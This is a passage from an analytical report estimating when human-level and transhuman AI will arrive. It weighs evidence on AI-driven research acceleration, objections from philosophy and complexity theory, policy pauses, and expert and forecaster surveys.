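The methods agree closely, but partly because they share evidence. The share of research and the METR estimate come from the same company, and one version of the index calculation also uses the staff's reports. The earliest date depends on how recent the acceleration is. The model gave a later date when Lifland and colleagues also required it to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

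Under their earlier model, a speed-up this large was very unlikely, and they couldn't determine why the model was wrong. This is a reason to take fast progress more seriously, but also to distrust a date that relies on an adjusted version of the same model. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible, but a few months of data from one company aren't enough to make it nearly certain.

Slower forecasts are only a few years later. In February 2026, before most of this evidence existed, Thomas Kwa published a model that forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. METR describes the model in *Notes*, its page of informal research updates.

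### Diminishing returns

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that AI would have to contribute 5 to 10 times as much to its own improvement for that improvement to sustain itself. Smith (2026) summarises the case in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

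METR's report, published less than six weeks later, considerably weakens the last point, but the other three points don't depend on it. Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress has sped up but that each unit of it requires more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Naam's factor of 5 to 10 is probably too high. Naam's chart of the strength of the process refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures of 9% and 15% imply a factor of less than two. Even they don't think the process was sustaining itself in September 2026.

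### Experiments, chips and training time

A more serious obstacle is that AI researchers need computers for their experiments. Twice as many researchers with the same chips can't run twice as many large experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling labour alone raises research output by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. This halves any r estimated with labour and computing growing together, so 1.2 would fall to 0.6 and 1.9 to 0.95. Because both are below 1, progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

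How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are enough. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might improve these predictions. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to settle the question.

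Tasks that AI can't do would also limit the speed-up. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly but people still had to do the rest, research could go at most ten times as fast.

Training is another delay, since a large run can take three months or more. In the example with r = 1.2, efficiency is doubling every three months by the seventh doubling. After that, developers would have to fit several doublings into each new model or improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Both may be possible, but the model of r doesn't account for training time.

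Improving chips takes even longer, because although AI may help design better ones, companies have to build factories and data centres before they can use them. If software alone can't sustain the acceleration, progress has to wait for this construction, and a process that might have taken months takes years.

### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently changed his mind on this question. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has become so good at, because in both fields AI can try huge numbers of ideas and check which work. Mathematicians often care more about new concepts than individual proofs, but AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why. Patel therefore expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

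Patel answered several critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Cindy Wu had objected that the hard part of AI research is choosing what to measure, since an AI can learn to score well on a bad measure without becoming more capable. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel accepted that much of the progress has come from better training data. But this mostly means better ways to filter data and to generate it artificially, which AI researchers do without expertise in other fields.

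Another critic uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace a video editor. He argues that better AI research produces better general methods. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, began as a way to improve translation but proved useful for much else.

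This is a good reply to the claim that progress in AI research would stay confined to AI research, but it is less convincing about speed. Patel expects automated research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. However, developers also used far more computing power for each new generation, so past gains don't show that better software could produce the same progress on its own.

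*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, is a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. They disagree mainly about whether better software can keep producing large gains with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence that it can.

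Erdil's position is more reasonable for the next three years, because fast progress before 2029 requires both full automation soon and an r that stays above 1 despite the shortage of chips. But it gives little reason to doubt the longer forecast, since Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, sixteen years before the earlier deadline.

### If the feedback is weak

Weak feedback would have little effect on the forecast of human-level AI, because the dates estimated from computing power and time horizons are based on steady or slower progress, without any speedup from AI. It could matter a great deal for transhuman AI, which might then arrive decades after human-level AI.

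Greenblatt's millionfold gain allows a rough estimate of the wait, assuming that more computing power and better software are interchangeable. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the slower calculations from biological anchors, a millionfold gain takes log(1,000,000)/log(2.5), or about 15 years. If software stops improving and chips alone raise effective compute 1.4-fold a year, it takes about 41 years.

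| Human-level AI arrives | Transhuman AI if r = 1.2 | If effective compute grows 2.5× a year | If only chips improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2034 | 2045 | 2071 |
| 2040 | 2044 | 2055 | 2081 |
| 2055 | 2059 | 2070 | 2096 |

The millionfold target may be too high, since a much smaller gain might produce a machine clearly better than the best experts. A thousandfold gain would halve the waits in the last two columns. On the other hand, Greenblatt starts with AI that already matches top experts, while this report's human-level threshold requires only professional ability.

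The evidence supports roughly an even chance that the feedback will be strong once AI does nearly all the research. The estimates of r are above 1, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could bring it below 1. Suppose human-level AI arrives by 2056. If the feedback is strong, the chance that transhuman AI also arrives by then is perhaps 95%, because only an arrival of human-level AI in the last few years would leave too little time. If the feedback is weak, the chance is perhaps 55%, because human-level AI would generally have to arrive by about 2041. Weighting the two cases equally gives 75%.

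Multiplying this by the 62% chance of human-level AI gives about a 47% chance of transhuman AI by 2056. A 2076 deadline allows another twenty years, which is enough in the strong case and usually enough in the weak one. If the chance of taking the step by then is 80% in the weak case, the average rises to 90%, and the chance of transhuman AI by 2076 is about 56%. This figure leaves out the possibility that human-level AI first arrives after 2056, which could raise it further.

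## Weighing the reasons to expect a longer wait

The estimates of 62% for human-level AI by 2056 and 47% for transhuman AI rest mainly on trends in computing power and measured ability. Critics doubt that these trends can continue far enough. Some think human-level AI is impossible, some think today's systems lack an ability that more computing won't supply, and others expect a shortage, a war or a government to interfere. A five-year delay hardly matters when the deadline is 2056 or 2076, so the importance of each objection depends on how much time it could add.

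### Dreyfus on skill and common sense

Hubert Dreyfus argued against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time followed rules that programmers had written down, and Dreyfus argued that skilled people don't work that way. A good driver, for example, doesn't calculate when to brake. Common sense is even harder to write down, because every fact depends on others. To understand that a guest who glances at the clock may want to leave, a program would need facts about parties, politeness and last trains, and rules for when each fact matters. Dreyfus thought people can do without this endless list because they have bodies, needs and years of practice.

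Dreyfus was largely right about those programs. The Cyc project began entering common-sense facts by hand in 1984, and decades of work produced nothing close to human understanding. But learning systems don't need written rules. They pick up skills from examples, much as Dreyfus said people do. Current language models easily explain why a guest might look at the clock.

Part of the objection still matters, because much professional know-how isn't written down and a system can't learn it from text. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) counts this tacit knowledge among the barriers that will take decades to remove. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) suggests paying people to record themselves at work and training the next model on the recordings. That would be slow for rare skills, but it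 is more likely to take years than decades.

### Penrose on Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that mathematics proves minds superior to machines. In 1931 Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct, for any program that proves theorems of arithmetic and never contradicts itself, a statement G that amounts to "this program cannot prove G". If the program did prove G, it could also confirm that it had done so, which would contradict G. So the program never proves G, and G is true. People can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, although the program can't prove it. The argument concludes, as *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) summarises it, that people can have mathematical insights that no computer can.

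More training wouldn't remove the limit. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) points out that each adjustment to a language model produces a new finite system with its own unprovable statement.

The weak point in Lucas and Penrose's argument is the assumption that the program never contradicts itself. Without it we can't conclude that G is true, and nobody could establish it for anything as complicated as a trained network or a human brain. The program can itself prove that *if* it never contradicts itself, then G is true, and this is all that the human reasoning proved. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that arithmetic can even verify its own consistency, provided that one doesn't insist on the particular formula Gödel used. The reply to Lucas and Penrose doesn't depend on this result.

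The AI proofs of 2026 don't strictly refute Penrose's argument, which is compatible with machines finding ordinary proofs. But they show that machines can do research mathematics despite whatever they lack. No profession depends on recognising Gödel's statements, so this objection is no reason to expect a longer wait.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. When the first edition came out, the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022) quoted Smith as saying that solving the problem would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus.

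Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on complex systems such as the weather and the stock market. These systems are chaotic, they never settle down because energy keeps flowing through them, and their parts and boundaries change, so past statistics stop applying. Mathematical models can only approximate such systems, and their predictions soon fail. People cope with complex systems, and the brain is one. But AI systems are just mathematical models, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AI can neither cope with the world as people do nor reproduce the brain.

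In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as this argument requires. Our best tools for dealing with hurricanes, for example, are imperfect computer models. Rough approximations may be enough for a machine if they are enough for us, and if they aren't, then we don't cope with hurricanes either.

Simon also distinguishes between copying one particular system and producing another of the same kind. Nobody can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but a model can produce a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. A human-level machine has to be intelligent, but it does not have to match anyone's brain in detail. Even if intelligence did require a complex system, computers can run complex systems. Training a neural network, for example, has several of the features that Landgrebe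 and Smith list.

Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect a longer wait for human-level AI, but chaos does limit what transhuman AI could do. Narayanan points out that no intelligence could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, and believes that people are already close to the best possible performance in a surprising number of tasks. If that is true of many professions, a machine could match the best experts without ever being clearly better.

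### A proof that learning is intractable

The most technical objection comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, but claim to have proved that training a machine on data cannot produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and every learning method that anyone will ever invent. The data consist of situations, s, paired with things people did in them. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

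Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it mustn't shrink too fast as descriptions get longer. Ingenia's program therefore has to do only slightly better than guessing, and Ingenia needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

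The proof links this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive some data and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and you must decide which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means, on an assumption that nearly all experts accept, that no method can solve every case quickly as the cases grow. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method on the data and checking whether the resulting program beat guessing. So if the assumption holds, Ingenia's method can't exist.

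Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw, which is that the proof works only if Ingenia's method must learn from *any* data that a computer can quickly generate, including data scrambled by a code. Human behaviour is one highly structured kind of data. Chess players, for instance, make legal moves. If you replace "human behaviour" with "labels on photographs", the same proof shows that no computer can learn to sort ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, though computers have done so since 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

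Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. But to prove that it is hard, someone would have to describe human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and allow for learning methods that suit it especially well, and nobody has done either.

*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes a similar argument about finding mathematical proofs, and measures the difficulty by the hardest cases of the general problem. Two years later, AI was proving famous conjectures. The general problem is still as hard, but mathematicians want proofs of particular statements, many of which are much easier than the worst case.

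Van Rooij and colleagues respond to such successes by saying that AI systems look human-like only in weak tests, and that rigorous ones would reveal errors in exponentially many situations. This may be true of human-likeness, but an AI engineer that designs sound bridges by unfamiliar methods would still satisfy the forecast. They also predicted that performance couldn't scale to real-world complexity. Since then, the longest time horizons have grown from about two hours to a working week.

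If any of these four arguments were right in the form its supporters intend, human-level AI would never arrive, or at least not by 2076. Davidson put the chance that human-level AI is impossible at 10%, but after the results of 2026, 1 or 2% seems enough.

### Learning on the job

A new employee is slow in the first week and much better after a year. AI systems mostly learn during training, and afterwards their connections stay fixed. They can keep notes and read them later, but Narayanan argues that when people sleep on a problem, they also improve the way they think about it and come back better at solving it. Narayanan found that research on continual learning, which should address this, mostly tries to stop networks from losing old skills as they learn new ones.

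Researchers have known about that difficulty, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. If we count each of the 37 years since then as a failure, Laplace's rule gives a 44% chance of a solution by 2056 and 57% by 2076. If human-level AI requires a solution, the wait could be decades longer.

These figures are probably too low. Far more researchers now have a reason to work on the problem, and companies can work around it by releasing a retrained model every few months and, between releases, having the system read every document and meeting transcript a firm has. For many jobs this may be as good as a year's experience. It is least likely to work where lessons are hard to put into words, such as which clients need careful handling. A delay of up to ten years is plausible, with a smaller chance of a much longer one.

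### Judgement without an answer key

AI learns fastest on tasks where a program can check the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones.

Their best evidence is a test of AI's ability to do research, which Narayanan described in July 2026. An AI agent gets a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have solved but whose solution they haven't yet published. The agent can't look up the answer, and the people who solved the problem can judge its work. In November Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Major machine-learning conferences also reject most papers by people, so rejection alone doesn't separate AI from an ordinary researcher. But the reviewers' lack of doubt suggests that these papers weren't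 close to being accepted.

Software development shows why this matters for ordinary jobs. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the company can take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of it. If AI did that third instantly and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would get done only 1.5 times as fast.

Reliability is a related problem. If a system always fails at the same tasks, a company can safely give it the others, but if it fails unpredictably, someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan reports that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. If professional work needs another 40 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, reaching that level at the same pace would take 8 to 16 years, until sometime between 2034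 and 2042.

The gap can grow even while open-ended ability improves, if the other kind of ability improves faster. Models' attempts at designing evaluations for METR, for example, improved noticeably within a year. If time horizons for real work grew at only a third of the long-run pace, they would still reach three working years by 2056.

Narayanan also suspects that creativity depends on compact ways of representing ideas and that AI systems lack them, but he presents this as an untested hypothesis. theahura replies to all such doubts that nobody has explained why AI couldn't learn any given thing a person can do. This is a fair answer to a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't help estimate how long the learning might take.

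### Physical skill

Robots are further behind. Language models could learn from an enormous supply of existing text, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel as they fit a pipe. Driving is among the physical jobs where machines have progressed most. Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, though people still resist them. According to theahura, investors are putting huge sums into robotics, and the field is constantly making major advances.

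Slow progress in robotics could delay the point when machines can do every job by decades. Surveyed researchers gave a median date of 2116 for that milestone. Slow robotics would not directly delay the threshold used here, which covers only non-physical work, but it could do so indirectly by slowing research that needs laboratories or new factories.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

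Narayanan describes four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start to use the products, and organisations rebuild themselves around them. Factory owners gained little when they replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years. Narayanan thinks organisations have barely begun the last stage with AI, even in software.

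If AI also takes 40 years, its full economic effect will come in about 2066. This delay would be in AI's use, but the forecast requires only that someone build a working system. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. Slow adoption could still delay the system itself by limiting the revenue AI companies need to pay for larger training runs.

The essay's argument is more relevant to transhuman AI. Narayanan believes that the limits of human performance depend more on tools and learning than on biology. AI is such a tool, so people who use it might stay ahead of AI working alone. If "the best human experts" means experts with the latest AI, every new model raises the standard that transhuman AI must beat. If it means the experts of 2025, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the standard is fixed and this objection gives no reason to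 expect a longer wait.

### Energy, chips, money and war

At the start of 2026, AI chips used about 0.3% of the world's electricity. If their demand doubled every year, it would reach 10% in about five years. Long before that, companies would be waiting for power stations and transmission lines to be built. Energy, along with chips and money, is a reason to expect slower growth from around 2030.

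Biological anchors give a rough idea of how much time a slowdown could add. If effective compute has grown 12-fold a year since mid-2025, it has now reached about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Suppose that growth slowed permanently at the start of 2027:

| Growth in effective compute | Reaches medium-horizon anchor | Reaches long-horizon anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 2036 | 2043 |
| 1.4× a year | 2053 | 2070 |
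| 1.2× a year | 2075 | 2107 |

The middle row is roughly what better chips would provide if spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving. Even then, both dates fall before 2076. Missing that deadline would also require chips to improve at only about half their recent rate.

Progress could slow if investors lose patience. Funding for AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and each of these "AI winters" lasted five to ten years. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* says that proofs about the hardness of problems contributed to the first. A third winter might add a similar delay, though AI companies now have many more paying customers than their predecessors did.

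A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could cut off the supply for years. Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running while other countries built chip factories, so five to ten years is a reasonable guess for this delay too. A large nuclear war could add many decades.

### The pauses and limits of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed training its next model to allow time to protect it from theft and make its behaviour more trustworthy. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to a September essay that called for slower development. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks, from November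 to January.

Six weeks without a training run slows progress by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes laws to limit the pace of development. One would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland estimated the median effect of each measure, assuming that companies keep the waiting periods in place throughout:

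| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

OpenAI's proposals would limit how capable AI may become. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested setting limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence and to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the limits could loosen as safety methods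 improved. Such an agreement might delay transhuman AI for years without delaying human-level AI.

### A lasting international halt

Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China will last. He therefore wants the United States to pause its research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

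Current politics favours Amodei's prediction. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. But there are small signs of cooperation. Amodei mentions a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. A serious accident could also change opinion quickly.

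Starting a halt would be easier than keeping it going. If computing per dollar keeps improving 1.5-fold a year, a training run that cost $500 million in 2025 will cost about $150,000 twenty years later, even without better algorithms. Inspectors can watch a few giant data centres, but not every organisation with $150,000. A halt that lasted until 2076 would therefore also have to restrict the manufacture and improvement of chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could enforce such limits, but they would have to keep cooperating for fifty years. The chance of a halt lasting that long is perhaps one in twenty. A slowdown of five or ten years is much more likely.

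### Years or decades

Most of the problems these objections raise would delay human-level AI by years. Suppose that it would otherwise arrive in 2035, but a funding collapse delays it by ten years, a chip shortage by eight and a negotiated slowdown by another ten. It would arrive in 2063, after the thirty-year deadline but well before the fifty-year one. The delays would probably overlap, since researchers could keep improving algorithms while chips were scarce.

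Only a few things could plausibly delay human-level AI past 2076. One of the arguments that it is impossible might be right in a form nobody has yet stated correctly. It might require an idea, perhaps about continual learning, that researchers fail to find in fifty years. Governments might agree to halt development and keep to the agreement, or a catastrophe might destroy the chip industry.

The 62% estimate for 2056 already accounts for the possibility that a necessary idea is missing, because the trends it relies on could stop short of human level. It does not account for war, financial collapse or political restraint. If there is a one in ten chance that these block human-level AI that would otherwise arrive by 2056, the estimate falls to about 56%. Limits like OpenAI's would mainly affect transhuman AI, so a one in five chance is more reasonable there, which lowers the 47% estimate to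 about 38%.

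## Using expert surveys and forecasters

The estimates of 56% for human-level AI by 2056 and 38% for transhuman AI depend on judgements about how long current trends will last. We can check these estimates against those of thousands of AI researchers and forecasters. Most surveys cover other years or use another threshold, so we have to convert their results first.

### What the expert panel's 2050 means

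The most useful survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), because its definition of AGI is the closest to the threshold used here. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the panel new questions every month. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covered 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The institute also questions superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events.

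In April and May 2026, the institute asked experts how likely it was that before 2100 more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, under its definition based on non-physical work. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

To get the overall chance for a given year, multiply by the 80%:

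- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

A straight line between the last two figures gives 48% by 2056, and a line from 60% by 2065 to 80% by 2100 gives 66% by 2076. The true figure for 2076 is probably slightly higher, since forecasts like this usually rise faster at first and then level off.

The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the panel's estimated chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

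Multiplying medians is only an approximation, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts answer as follows:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 16%. The two methods would agree exactly if the experts who thought AGI most likely also expected it soonest. Real experts probably come closer to that pattern than these three do, so the error in the 40% figure is likely to be modest.

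The forecast date also includes the time the panel takes to agree that AGI has arrived. Questions about what a panel will think can be confusing. For example, respondents to an earlier LEAP question estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement. Someone could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it was. The AGI question avoids this problem because respondents give a probability.

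### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to around 20,000 people and about 15% took part. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%. The 2016 dates come from *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a prediction market question.

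| Survey | Respondents | Machines better at all tasks | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the fourth survey, which had 1,580 respondents in December 2024.

Researchers' expected wait for AI that can do "all tasks" fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so they do not always place human-level AI the same number of years ahead.

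The combined forecast is an average of individual forecasts and does not describe a typical researcher. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the 1,714 curves for the "all tasks" question. If half the researchers were certain of AI by 2030 and the rest were certain it would take until 2150, the average would show a 50% chance of AI by any year in between, though no researcher would believe that.

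We can estimate the chance for other years by assuming that the yearly chance of success stays constant. If the even-chance date is *T* years away, the chance within *t* years is

P = 1 − 2^(−t/T).

For "all tasks", *T* is 24 years from 2023, which gives 61% by 2056 and 78% by 2076. For "all occupations", *T* is 93 years, which gives 22% by 2056 and 33% by 2076. The curve fits the survey's early estimates well. It gives 11% for all tasks by 2027 and 10% for all occupations by 2037, and Grace and colleagues report 10% for both. The curve may be too high for 2076, because some researchers expect AI to take centuries.

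AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the 39-point difference for 2056 comes from the wording. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may picture people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, even when machines are better at every task. They may also not have thought very carefully. The combined forecast has machines beating people at everything by 2047, yet the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* calls the 2023 study "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

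AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the data by pooling both questions and using the median researcher's forecast instead of the average. The median forecast is a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Linear interpolation between those points gives about 29% by 2056 and 51% by 2076. The median is lower than the average, probably because some researchers are very confident that AI will come early.

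An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Taking 2045 as the even-chance date and drawing another straight line gives these results:

| Survey | By 2056 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 48% | 66% |
| AI Impacts, all tasks, 2023 | 61% | 78% |
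| AI Impacts, all occupations, 2023 | 22% | 33% |
| AI Impacts, both questions pooled, 2023 | 29% | 51% |
| Müller and Bostrom | 65% | 90% |

Both AI Impacts questions include physical work, so they set a stricter standard than LEAP does. They also assume that science continues without major disruption, which makes the forecasts more optimistic. LEAP deserves the most weight because it is recent and does neither of these things.

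### Metaculus and the doubts about scaling

Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, nearly 2,000 forecasts averaged a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, which implies a chance well above 50% by 2056. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the same definition, and their median answer was a 25% chance by 2048. Some of the 19-year difference is due to ChatGPT, which came out after the superforecasters answered. But Metaculus also attracts people unusually interested in AI, and the tests in its definition of AGI don't cover the long projects that professional work requires.

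A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) found that 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question didn't ask for a date, and researchers may find new methods, but critics often quote the result as evidence that AGI is far away. Suppose someone gives current methods a 20% chance of producing human-level AI by 2056 and, if those fail, gives new methods a 50% chance of producing it by then. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, so a person can agree with the 76% and still think human-level AI is more likely than not within thirty years.

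### How good the forecasts have been

The worst recent forecasting error was in mathematics. AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 the researchers expected this to take until 2050. In December 2024, their median forecast was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow.

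In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders came closest but were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

Todd also underestimated AI progress in his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He partly blames his assumption that the faster progress since 2024 would slow towards its earlier rate.

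A grading by Epoch AI is more favourable to forecasters. It covers 421 people who predicted in a survey by the website AI Digest how AI would stand at the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 73% |
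| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these people expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, which made them far more optimistic about AI than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. Their optimism helped them on the benchmarks, where the median forecast was close or too low on all but SWE-bench Verified. They predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, expected a lower score a year later.

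Superforecasters have not always done worst. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open. If that horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours in October 2026. All three medians would then be too late, with the superforecasters' the closest.

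Overall, company leaders have the best recent record, followed by AI enthusiasts. But leaders can see the next generation of models before anyone else, which helps far more with forecasts for next year than for 2056. Forecasters were also right about some of the slower effects of AI. Todd notes that most of them expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

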